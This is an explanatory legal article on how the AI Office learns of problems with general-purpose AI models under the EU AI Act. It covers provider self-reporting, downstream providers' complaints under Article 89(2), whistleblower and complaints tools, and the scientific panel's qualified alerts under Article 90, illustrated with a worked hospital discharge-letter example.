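# Downstream provider complaints and scientific panel alerts under the EU AI Act

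## How the AI Office hears of problems with general-purpose AI models

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its rules concern AI systems, the finished products that people and organisations use, but one chapter concerns general-purpose AI models, the large models underneath a great many of those products. The European Commission supervises the companies that make these models, and does so through its AI Office. (In law the two are the same body: wherever the Act mentions the AI Office, it means the Commission.)

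Much of what the AI Office knows about a model comes from the company that made it, but two provisions of the AI Act let others report problems. Article 89(2) allows companies that build products on a model to complain that its maker has broken the Act. Article 90 allows a panel of independent scientific experts to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model's risks. How much either route can add to the AI Office's knowledge depends on what the maker already has to report, and its usefulness also depends on what the AI Office can do with the information.

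### From laboratory to user

In a hypothetical supply chain, a laboratory in California trains a large language model and sells access to it in the EU. A software company in Ghent connects the model to a program that drafts discharge letters for hospitals. A hospital in Lyon buys the program, a doctor there signs the letters, and patients take their medicines as the letters instruct.

The laboratory's product is a general-purpose AI model. Article 3 of the Act defines this as a model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into a variety of downstream systems. The definition leaves out models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. The European Commission explains in its Q&A on the Act that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI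 system. The Ghent program has those components, so it is an AI system.

Under the Act, the laboratory is the model provider because it develops the model and places it on the EU market. The Ghent company is a downstream provider, meaning that it provides an AI system that integrates an AI model. The hospital is a deployer because it uses the system under its own authority, and the patient has no special title.

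One company can hold several of these roles. A laboratory that puts its own model into its own chatbot is a model provider and also, under Article 3(68), a downstream provider. Selling only the chatbot does not exempt it from the rules for models. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) treats the model as on the market once the provider's own system is. Models used only internally are excepted if they meet further conditions, but the most capable models do not qualify.

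The Act puts the most capable general-purpose models in a separate class, models with systemic risk. These have "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises as models improve. In practice, classification depends largely on how much computation was used in training. The Act as adopted in 2024 presumes high-impact capabilities when training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and the Commission can change that figure.

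The Act also defines "systemic risk" as a risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities and can spread "at scale across the value chain". The risk must also have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's August 2026 notice, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, gives as examples chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. A defect in the laboratory's model can spread to every product built on it, whereas a mistake in the Ghent company's own code affects the hospitals that buy its program.

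### What the model provider must report

The first report is the provider's own notice that the model exists, which Article 52 requires once a model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities or is known to be going to meet it. The provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest, so the duty can begin during training. The provider may submit arguments with its notification that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently supported, it rejects them and the model remains classified as presenting systemic risk.

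The Commission may designate a model as posing systemic risk even if the provider has not notified the Commission of it, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert. The provider can then ask for a reassessment, but no earlier than six months after the decision and only with new and detailed reasons. The Commission must also publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, while protecting trade secrets.

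After notification comes the duty to report what goes wrong. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces Article 55(1)(c), which requires providers of systemic-risk models to track and document serious incidents and to report the relevant information "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. The report also has to cover possible corrective measures. A serious incident, in Article 3(49), is an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

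- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under Union law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The definition is awkward to apply to models because it concerns AI systems, while the duty in Article 55 falls on the maker of the model. Suppose the program from Ghent writes ten times the correct dose into a discharge letter and the patient dies. That is a serious incident, but it happens in a product that the laboratory does not run, at a hospital with which it has no contract. The laboratory may hear of it late, or hear only that "the software" made a mistake. The definition also requires one of the listed results to have occurred. Article 3(49) does not apply if a pharmacist notices the dose in time, or if the laboratory's staff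 see the model do something alarming in a test that harms nobody.

The Act's phrase "without undue delay" sets no number of days, but the Code of Practice does. The Code is a voluntary document of July 2025 that signatories use to show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55. Its Safety and Security chapter, which the chairs and vice-chairs of the working groups drew up (Samwald, Bengio et al., *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025), sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents in Commitment 9. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, a violation of fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. The Code's coverage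 of cybersecurity breaches goes beyond the Act's definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49), which does not list them.

Every reporting deadline runs from when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement. The Dutch organisation ALLAI points out in its *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) that a signatory must report a disruption of infrastructure even if it only reasonably suspects that its model was the cause. This lowers the standard of proof, but the deadline still does not start if the signatory has not heard of the event.

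The Commission has tried to make reporting easier. In November 2025, it published a template for serious incident reports on systemic-risk models (MLex, 2025). It also maintains that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, compares this with the treatment of data breaches under EU data protection law, where notification does not automatically lead to sanctions, and leaves open whether the principle will hold in practice.

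Not every large developer has signed the Code. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories in May 2026, and names Meta as the most prominent company that had not signed. A provider of a systemic-risk model that has not signed must still report without undue delay, but it has not committed to doing so within a set number of days. According to Christoph, companies outside the Code can expect more information requests under the Commission's guidelines.

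Article 73 separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems (systems for sensitive uses such as employment or law enforcement) to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 expressly does not cover the duty of model providers. In July 2026, the European Parliament and the Council amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Where the AI Office itself supervises a high-risk system, chiefly because the same company made both the system and the model inside it, the incident report now goes to the AI Office, which passes the relevant information on to the national authority. An independent firm like the one in Ghent still reports to a national authority if its program counts as high-risk, and the AI Office learns of the incident only if somebody forwards the report.

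### What the AI Office can do once it knows

The AI Office prefers to start by talking to providers, and its formal powers are for cases where that is not enough. In an explanation of what would change in August 2026, the European Commission called its "technical compliance dialogues" with providers a first tool of choice and said it would continue and, if anything, intensify them.

Article 91 lets the Commission request the documentation that a provider must draw up under Articles 53 and 55, and any further information needed to assess compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, what it wants and by when, and the fines for a false answer. A provider may answer through its lawyers but remains fully responsible for what they send. The panel can also ask the Commission to make such a request on its behalf.

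Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The Office may do this to assess the provider's compliance, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at Union level, "in particular" after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. It can investigate systemic risks without first finding that information insufficient, which is part of why the panel's alerts matter. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and may request access to the model through programming interfaces or other technical means, including access to source code.

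In July 2026, the Commission adopted Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, which clarified how far that access goes. It may extend to the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, and may include every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. This matters for self-reporting because evaluators with employee-level access can test whether the provider's documents are true, instead of relying on what the provider chose to write down.

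Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and, for companies outside the EU, an authorised representative. It may also request that the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It may request measures to reduce a systemic risk to the Union only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about one. A provider that fails to carry out a requested measure commits an offence. If a provider of a systemic-risk model offers suitable commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission may make them binding and close the matter.

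Article 93 lets the Commission simply request compliance with certain duties, but those in Article 55 are not among them. The Commission can request measures to mitigate systemic risks only after an evaluation, which takes time. Under the implementing regulation, it can act faster in an emergency. Before opening formal proceedings, it may order interim measures if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. Such an order requires only a prima facie finding of an infringement and can keep a model off the market.

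Article 94, in the version Mishcon de Reya publishes, gives providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance of products. An authority must give its reasons, tell the company what remedies it has and, unless the matter is too urgent, hear the company before acting. If the Commission intends to impose a fine, the implementing regulation adds more detailed safeguards. The provider receives the preliminary findings and has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages. It may see the documents behind the findings, with business secrets removed, and outside lawyers and experts it hires may as a rule see the full file.

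Article 101 caps fines at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that 3% of Alphabet's turnover would exceed €9 billion. The same cap applies to infringing the Act's rules, ignoring an information request or answering it misleadingly, failing to carry out a measure under Article 93, and refusing access for an evaluation. The Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

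Christoph also gives a lower maximum, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for providers that fail to comply with information requests or deny access to a model. That is a mistake, at least under the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, after the Omnibus, because Article 101 has no second tier of fines. A lower ceiling might make it cheaper for a provider to mislead the Commission than to admit a serious breach. Article 101 sets the same maximum for a misleading answer as for the breach it conceals.

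The Commission has five years from the conduct in question to impose a fine. The five years restart each time the Commission requests information or access, issues an invitation to a structured dialogue or opens proceedings, up to a limit of ten years. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Articles 91 to 93 do not allow officials to enter a model provider's premises. The Omnibus allows the AI Office to carry out inspections, including examining records and sealing rooms, but only for the AI systems it supervises. The Office could therefore inspect a laboratory because of a chatbot it sells, but not a laboratory that sells only access to its model.

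### When the rules apply

The duties of model providers began on 2 August 2025. For a year the Commission could talk to providers and receive their notifications and reports, but it could not compel them to do anything. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that this year was meant to give providers time to work with the AI Office towards the standard. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

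The Omnibus did not change these dates, but it postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The AI Office will therefore be enforcing duties on providers of general-purpose AI models for some time before many of the duties on downstream companies apply.

### The channels into the AI Office

Recital 162, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, envisages that the AI Office will investigate without waiting for providers to report, either on its own initiative or at the request of national market surveillance authorities, and with the help of complaints from downstream providers. The AI Office depends heavily on information from others because its own capacity to watch the market seems limited. Christoph describes the unit for systemic-risk models as small, and cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain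 that recommended at least 160 staff for the supervision of general-purpose models by 2030. The Omnibus now requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office, but also gives it a large number of AI systems to supervise.

By August 2026 the Commission had opened three reporting channels to outsiders. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) introduces one of them, a form that downstream providers can use only to complain that a model provider has infringed Articles 53 to 55. Complainants must identify themselves.

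The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* is for people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or of AI systems that the AI Office supervises. According to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026), these include employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. They may stay anonymous, and the AI Office can ask them further questions through a secure inbox without learning who they are. The tool opened in November 2025, but Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* noted that legal protection against retaliation would begin only in August 2026. Of all the channels, this one brings the AI Office closest to what the provider itself knows, since an engineer there may have seen a test result that the company decided not to mention.

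The general complaints tool is open to the most complainants but is the least useful for reporting problems with models. Any person or organisation may complain through it, under their own name. But the European Commission restricts it to AI systems under the AI Office's exclusive competence. With some exceptions, these are systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. PPC Land, a trade publication on advertising technology, lists YouTube, TikTok and Google Search among the platforms and search engines this covers. The tool expressly excludes complaints about infringements of Articles 53 to 55, which set out the core duties of model providers.

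In the example, the company in Ghent can complain to the AI Office about the laboratory, and an engineer at the laboratory can report it anonymously. The doctor in Lyon, the patient's family, or a university researcher who finds the same fault in the model has no procedure for complaining to the AI Office about the laboratory. They can complain to a national authority about the Ghent program. Otherwise, they depend on someone with standing to raise the problem.

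| Channel | Who may use it | For what |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reporting (Articles 52 and 55, Code of Practice) | Model providers | Notification that a model meets the systemic-risk condition; serious incidents; documents for the AI Office |
| Complaint (Article 89(2)) | Downstream providers, under their own name | Alleged infringements of Articles 53 to 55 by a model provider |
| Qualified alert (Article 90) | The panel, by majority | A model that poses a risk at Union level or meets the systemic-risk conditions |
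| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or of AI systems that the AI Office supervises; anonymously if they wish | Suspected breaches of the Act |
| General complaints tool (Article 85) | Any person or organisation, under their own name | Alleged infringements concerning AI systems under the AI Office's exclusive competence; not Articles 53 to 55 |

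## What the law gives downstream providers who want to complain

One short paragraph of the AI Act gives the Ghent company the right to complain about the laboratory. In July 2026, the Commission provided a template and an email address for these complaints.

### The three things a complaint must contain

Article 89 belongs to the part of the Act on supervising model providers. Its second paragraph, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 89* reproduces, gives downstream providers "the right to lodge a complaint alleging an infringement of this Regulation". The complaint must be "duly reasoned" and must contain at least:

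- the model provider's point of contact;
- the relevant facts, the provisions concerned, and the reason why the complainant thinks the model provider infringed them;
- any other information the complainant considers relevant, including, where appropriate, what it has gathered on its own initiative.

The point of contact is easy to find when the provider publishes one. Google, for example, has a page called *EU AI Act Model Documentation Point Of Contact*, where downstream providers and authorities can send questions about its models' documentation. Setting out the facts and provisions takes most of the work, because the company must tie a grievance such as "the model has got worse since the spring" to an article of the Act. The last item, any other information the complainant considers relevant, is an odd minimum requirement because the complainant decides what to include, but it suggests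 that the legislature expected companies to run tests and keep logs.

Article 89(2) does not require the complainant to have suffered a loss or to have approached the model provider first. It also does not require the alleged breach to affect the complainant's own product.

### Who counts as a downstream provider

Under Article 3, a provider of an AI system is anyone who develops a system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name or trademark, whether or not they charge for it. A downstream provider is one whose system integrates an AI model. A student who releases a free app built on a commercial model therefore fits the definition, as does a large software company.

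The definition excludes the hospital, its doctors and its patients. It also excludes a researcher who has only tested the model, a rival laboratory that sells access to its own model but no finished product, and the authors and publishers whose works went into the training data. PPC Land expects publishers' main interest in the new channel to be the copyright rules, but they can use it only if they also provide an AI system, such as a chatbot that searches their archive.

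Some of those excluded could meet the definition with little effort. If the hospital had its own letter-writing program built and ran it under its own name, it would be a provider. The researcher could publish a small application that uses the model. The Act sets no minimum number of users, although the Commission might not count an application built only to gain standing.

There are also several borderline cases.

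A laboratory that runs a chatbot on its own model is also a downstream provider, so under the wording of Article 89(2) it could complain about a competitor's model. However, the European Commission's page for its general complaints tool describes the downstream channel as one for systems that contain a model "from another provider", which would exclude the laboratory. The Act is the better guide, since a web page cannot narrow a definition in a regulation. Complaints from rivals would be self-interested, but few others could judge a laboratory's safety testing as well.

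A company that uses an openly released model can complain under what seems the more natural reading of the definition of "downstream provider". The doubt arises because the definition refers to models "provided by another entity based on contractual relations", and a company that downloads a model's weights from a public website has signed nothing. Whether accepting the licence makes a contract may depend on national law. But the quoted phrase follows the words "regardless of whether", which suggests that the source of the model is not meant to matter.

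A downstream provider that builds on a free and open-source model may have little to complain about. Article 53(2) exempts providers of such models from the duty to supply documentation to downstream providers, unless the models pose systemic risk. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) cites the legal scholar Philipp Hacker's view that it remains unclear how open a model must be to qualify. If the exemption applies, the model provider's main remaining duties are to have a copyright policy and to publish a summary of the training data.

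**A company that has fine-tuned a model** has trained an existing model further on its own data. Under Commission guidance of 18 July 2025, it becomes the provider of a new model only in some cases, the law firm CMS explains in *General-purpose AI models*. The guidance's indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Teichmann treats this threshold as a grey area in urgent need of guidance, which seems overstated, because very few software companies come anywhere near a third. A company below the threshold remains an ordinary downstream provider as long as it supplies a system. A company above it is also a model provider, and would have to show that the fault was in the original model and not in its own changes. A company that sells only the fine-tuned model, with no product around it, provides no AI system and so cannot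 complain.

Article 53(1)(b) requires model providers to give documentation to companies that *intend* to integrate the model, but Article 3(68) defines a downstream provider as one whose system already integrates a model. If a start-up asks for the documentation, receives nothing and abandons its product, the model provider has clearly breached its obligation, but the start-up has no standing to report it. If the start-up had built the product on a competing model instead, it would be a downstream provider, because the definition requires only that the system integrate "an AI model".

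### Which infringements the channel accepts

Article 89(2) lets downstream providers complain about any infringement of "this Regulation", but the European Commission limits its complaint channel to Articles 53 to 55. These articles cover documentation, copyright, the training-data summary and authorised representatives. For systemic-risk models, they also cover evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity.

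There is a good argument for some narrowing. The Act also regulates employers, importers and police forces, but a complaint must name a model provider's point of contact, so it is unlikely to be about them. Recital 162, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88* reprints, likewise refers to complaints about "the rules on providers of general-purpose AI models". But those rules include Article 52, which requires a provider to notify the Commission that its model meets the condition for systemic risk. A downstream provider that suspects a laboratory of hiding the size of a training run has a right to complain under the Act, but the Commission's form does not cover that complaint. The downstream provider could still write to the Commission and rely on Article 89(2) directly.

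The channel also does not cover a duty that may matter more to companies in sensitive fields. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of the model inside it to agree in writing what information, technical access and help the supplier will give. The amended text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, expressly includes AI models among the things supplied and makes breaches subject to national penalties. Suppliers of open-source general-purpose models are not exempt. The duty will not apply before December 2027. Once it does, a company whose supplier refuses to sign will have to go to a national authority.

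A company can enforce a written agreement in court without waiting for a regulator, as it would have to with a complaint. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) points to standard clauses that companies can already use, including a set drafted for public procurement with the Commission's support. But a small company may not be able to persuade a large laboratory to accept them.

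A complaint about a model released before August 2025 may be too early, because the model's provider has until August 2027 to comply. That grace period also covers the summary of training data, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*.

### The form

The Commission published the complaint channel on 31 July 2026, two days before its enforcement powers began. The complainant downloads a template, completes the mandatory fields, signs it and emails it to a dedicated address. The complaint can be in any official EU language. It must explain why the complainant qualifies as a downstream provider and give enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged infringement. The Commission encourages supporting documents but does not require them.

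The signature and the explanation of status go beyond the three items in Article 89(2). Both requirements are reasonable, since the Commission has to check who is entitled to complain, but they rule out anonymity. According to PPC Land, which examined the channel's privacy statement, the Commission will not process a complaint if mandatory information is missing.

After submitting a complaint, the complainant receives a reference number to use in later correspondence. The Commission has committed to handling complaints confidentially and to telling complainants if their complaint is ineligible or outside its remit.

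The model provider may see a complaint even if the European Commission handles it confidentially. PPC Land reports that the accused company can obtain access to the file to defend itself. Under the implementing regulation that the Commission adopted in July 2026, anyone who voluntarily supplies documents for proceedings agrees that the Commission may grant such access. PPC Land also reports that the Commission keeps personal data for ten years after closing a file.

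Complainants can protect their business secrets, but the Commission may require them to justify their confidentiality claims for each document, supply a redacted version and describe what they have removed. If they don't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. If it rejects a claim, they have one week to object. In exceptional circumstances, it can withhold a document even from the provider's outside lawyers if disclosure would harm the complainant more than it would help the provider's defence.

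A company that fears retaliation from its supplier cannot count on the channel to hide its identity. The same concern applies to the separate draft rules for proceedings about AI systems, which do not cover complaints about models. Risto Uuk and Eliška Andrš ask the Commission to strengthen the protection of third parties who provide information in the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026).

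A complaint may also expose the complainant to scrutiny, because evidence that a model fails is often evidence that the complainant's own product fails. The Commission may pass information to national market surveillance authorities, which may supervise that product. PPC Land notes that the general complaints tool requires the complainant's consent before a referral, while the privacy statement for downstream complaints requires only that the transfer be legal.

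### A worked example

Suppose the laboratory released its model in March 2026 under a commercial licence. The documentation gives a maximum input of 400 pages, so the company in Ghent feeds entire patient files into the model. In September, a hospital reports that some discharge letters leave out allergies. The company investigates and finds that the model often overlooks information in the middle of files longer than about 100 pages, which the documentation does not mention.

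The first part of the form is simple. The company gives the laboratory's point of contact, attaches its contract for access to the model, and shows that it sells the program under its own name. It then has to choose a provision. The obvious one is Article 53(1)(b), which, in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, requires the laboratory's documentation to give companies that build AI systems "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and allow them to meet their own duties under the Act. The documentation must also contain at least the items listed in Annex XII.

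Annex XII includes the maximum size of inputs, which the laboratory has stated correctly, but has no entry for known weaknesses. The laboratory could supply every item on the list and still infringe Article 53(1)(b), because giving downstream providers a good understanding of the model is a separate requirement. Such an infringement is harder to prove than a missing item, because people can disagree about how good an understanding has to be.

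The company has collected several pieces of evidence, which do not all help equally.

| Evidence | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Thirty letters that omit an allergy | The product fails, possibly because of the company's own code |
| A test that puts the same allergy at the start, middle and end of a file and sends it straight to the model | The model itself has the weakness, which is not in itself an infringement |
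| The documentation for the version in use, with the 400-page figure and no warning | The laboratory did not disclose the weakness there |
| An email in which a laboratory engineer calls it a "known issue", sent before the latest edition of the documentation | The laboratory knew and still left it out |
| A written question to the laboratory that has gone unanswered for a month | If the laboratory has signed the Code of Practice, probably a failure to keep its commitment to answer such requests within 14 days |
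| Cancelled contracts worth €200,000 | The company lost money, which might matter in a civil claim |

The letters and cancelled contracts show only that the product was bad. To show a breach, the company needs the test and the documentation together, plus an explanation of why a company in its position needed the missing information. That explanation is fairly strong here, because a stated limit of 400 pages encourages customers to submit long documents, and a reader would assume that the model can use what it accepts. The engineer's email is not strictly necessary, since Article 53(1)(b) concerns what the documentation enables its readers to understand. The email would matter later if the Commission considered a fine, because it can fine a provider only for intentional or negligent conduct.

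No document can list every weakness of a general-purpose model, and the laboratory might reply that any competent developer tests long inputs before using them in a hospital. It might also point to a warning elsewhere in the documentation, or show that the company was reading an old version. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* partly supports the company. It links the information that model providers owe to what downstream providers need to meet their own legal obligations, and argues that model providers should state whether, and under what conditions, their model is suitable for high-risk uses.

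The complaint would be much easier to prove if the weakness had appeared with a June update and the documentation still described the March version. Article 53(1)(b) requires providers to keep the documentation up to date, so the company would need little more than the test results and the dates of the update and the documentation.

Suppose instead that a patient died after an allergy was omitted, and that the laboratory's model is a systemic-risk model. The company might suspect that the laboratory never reported the death as a serious incident under Article 55. It cannot prove this because it cannot see the reports the laboratory sends to the AI Office. But if it can prove when it told the laboratory about the death, the AI Office can check whether a report arrived.

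### What the complainant gets in return

Article 89(2) gives the company a right to complain but no express right to an answer. It sets no deadline for the Commission, does not require it to investigate or to give reasons if it declines, and does not provide for a hearing or access to the file. The channel also gives the company a reference number and tells it if its complaint is ineligible. An eligible complaint that the AI Office considers unimportant could therefore go unanswered indefinitely.

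The implementing regulation on proceedings against model providers improves downstream providers' position in one respect. If the Commission opens proceedings following a downstream provider's complaint and then finds no grounds for a fine, it must let the complainant express its views before closing the case. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

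The complainant has a right to comment only if the Commission has opened proceedings, which it "may" do but need not. If the Commission looks into the complaint informally and drops it, the complainant has no such right. Even when the right applies, the complainant has to comment without seeing the file, which only the model provider can access. Under Article 101(2), as the European Commission publishes it, only the model provider has the right to be heard on preliminary findings. The regulation also gives the complainant no say in any commitments that the model provider offers to settle the matter.

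The right to comment could still be useful. The Commission may reopen a closed case if it relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, and a company that works with the model every day may notice a false statement that officials would miss. But the company would need to know what the laboratory told the Commission.

The Omnibus shows that the legislature could have been more generous to downstream providers. It left Article 89, which covers their complaints, unchanged, but added Article 75(2a), which lets national authorities ask the AI Office to act against an AI system that the Office supervises. The request must contain much the same information as a downstream complaint. Within four months, the AI Office must tell the authority whether it intends to use its powers and, if not, why. If it proceeds, it must send periodic updates.

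A complainant who hears nothing from the Commission can complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The Ombudsman can criticise how the Commission handled a complaint but cannot order it to open proceedings.

### How commentators see the right

There is little scholarship on Article 89(2) so far. The Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) introduced what it calls the first scholarly commentary devoted to the rules on general-purpose models. At its launch in April 2026, the commentary covered Chapter V, which contains the model providers' duties, while Article 89 is in Chapter IX.

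PPC Land takes the most favourable view. It argues that a company dissatisfied with its supplier's answers previously had "bargaining power and little else", and calls a complaint the cheapest way to start an expensive process. It also expects the lack of anonymity to limit how often companies use the channel. Complaining is cheap for the complainant, but a complaint only gives the Commission a reason to consider starting proceedings.

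A better reason to value these complaints is that companies and users further down the supply chain are closer to the harms that arise in particular settings. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), an analysis of how the Act applies to AI systems that act with some autonomy, observes that providers of systemic-risk models usually cannot see those harms. Teichmann makes the related point that companies building on a model rely on its provider's documentation when they assess their own risks. They are likely to be among the first to find out when that documentation is wrong.

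In 2021, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised the Commission's original proposal in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* because, unlike data protection law, it did not let people affected by AI systems complain to the authorities. They argued that the draft lacked any "bottom-up force" to hold regulators to account for weak enforcement. The final Act partly answers this criticism by letting anyone complain about an AI system. The criticism still largely applies to models, because the people affected have no right to complain about them and the companies that do have this right cannot make the Commission act.

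The right to complain is a weak remedy for the company in Ghent, because it brings no compensation and may bring no reply. Complaints are more promising as a source of information for the AI Office, particularly about poor documentation. The company already has the document that the laboratory supplied and can show where its product went wrong. The AI Office can request the laboratory's internal test results under Article 91 and compare them with that document.

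## How the scientific panel issues a qualified alert and what follows

A downstream provider can use the complaint channel only to allege that a model's provider has broken the AI Act. The scientific panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert when a model looks dangerous, or looks capable enough to count as a systemic-risk model, even if its provider has followed every rule.

Article 90 of the Act sets out when the scientific panel may issue a qualified alert. The procedure is in a separate law, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), referred to here as the panel regulation.

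### Grounds for an alert

Under Article 90(1), which the European Commission's *Article 90* reproduces, the panel may send an alert if it "has reason to suspect" that a general-purpose AI model:

- "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" (the risk ground); or
- meets the conditions in Article 51, which determines which models count as systemic-risk models (the classification ground).

"Reason to suspect" is a much lower standard than the "serious and substantiated concern" the Commission needs to request measures to reduce a systemic risk. The panel needs only enough evidence to justify looking into the matter.

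The Act does not define a "concrete identifiable" risk. A test in which a particular model writes working code to shut down a controller used in several countries' electricity grids would probably qualify, while a general worry that language models will help criminals presumably would not. "Union level" seems to exclude harm confined to one hospital or city, but it is unclear whether harm throughout a single large member state would count.

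The panel can send an alert on the risk ground even if the provider has not broken the law. Article 55 obliges providers of systemic-risk models to assess and mitigate risks, but not to eliminate them. A provider could test its model carefully, fix everything it found, and still release it with a weakness that nobody had thought to test for. The panel could send an alert about that weakness, and the Commission could then request changes to the model. The Commission could not fine the provider for the weakness alone, because a fine requires an infringement. Many infringements, however, give the panel no ground for an alert. For example, a provider without a copyright policy breaches Article 53 but does not usually endanger anyone.

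The classification ground is circular if taken literally. Under Article 51, a model is classified as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model that qualifies only through such a decision does not meet the conditions until the Commission has decided, and by then an alert is unnecessary. The Act's preamble, in the text reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*, offers a solution by requiring the panel only to suspect that a model meets the criteria that "would lead to" classification, so the panel can report a model that the Commission has not yet classified.

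### Which models the panel may report

Article 90 is inconsistent about which models it covers. Paragraph 1 lets the panel report any general-purpose AI model, but paragraph 3 requires the alert to name the point of contact for the provider of the model "with systemic risk concerned". Read strictly, paragraph 3 would limit alerts to models already classified as having systemic risk.

The better view is that the panel may report any general-purpose model and that "with systemic risk" in paragraph 3 is a drafting slip. Limiting alerts to models with systemic risk would leave the panel nothing to report under the classification ground. The limit is more plausible for the risk ground, because the title of Article 90 refers to "systemic risks", which the Act defines as specific to high-impact capabilities, and most general-purpose models do not have these. But paragraph 1 sets the conditions for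 an alert, while paragraph 3 only lists its contents, and recital 163 repeats the broader wording of paragraph 1.

A harder problem is that the AI Office may have limited power to investigate an ordinary model after an alert. Suppose the panel finds that outsiders can take control of any program built on a small but popular model. Article 92(1)(b), as adopted in 2024, allows evaluations to investigate systemic risks only for models in the systemic-risk class. The AI Office could evaluate the small model under Article 92(1)(a), but only to check whether the provider complies with the Act, and only if an information request has not produced enough. Since providers of ordinary models have few safety duties, the evaluation might have little to check. The panel could reduce this problem by relying on both grounds for an alert at once, if it can argue that the model's popularity gives it an impact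 equivalent to that of the most capable models.

### Preparing and voting on an alert

Under Article 7(2) of the panel regulation, members may decide "at any time" to prepare an alert on their own initiative. This improves on the Commission's draft of October 2024, which provided only for the panel's Secretariat to appoint somebody to prepare one (quoted, with proposed amendments, in the Future of Life Institute's *EU Scientific Panel Feedback*, 2024). The AI Office runs the Secretariat with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. If members had needed an appointment, the AI Office, which receives the alerts, would have had a say in whether anyone started writing them.

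The Commission pays panel members only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so members who act on their own initiative work unpaid, although the Commission can reimburse their travel. This could discourage members from preparing alerts that need weeks of testing.

Members can collect evidence from outsiders at a hearing. If at least three of them want one, the Chair may ask the Secretariat to organise it. The Commission must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded, so a hearing about a single model would warn its provider that an alert might follow. (Obtaining the provider's own documents involves a separate and stricter procedure.)

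The alert must give the model provider's point of contact, the relevant facts, the panel's reasons, and anything else the panel considers relevant. A downstream provider's complaint must contain almost the same information, but the alert does not have to name the provisions infringed, since the model provider may not have infringed any.

The panel can send the alert only if "at least a simple majority of the members" votes to do so. According to the European Commission, the panel has 60 members, so an alert needs 31 votes. The majority is counted from all members, not only those who vote, so not replying has the same effect as voting against.

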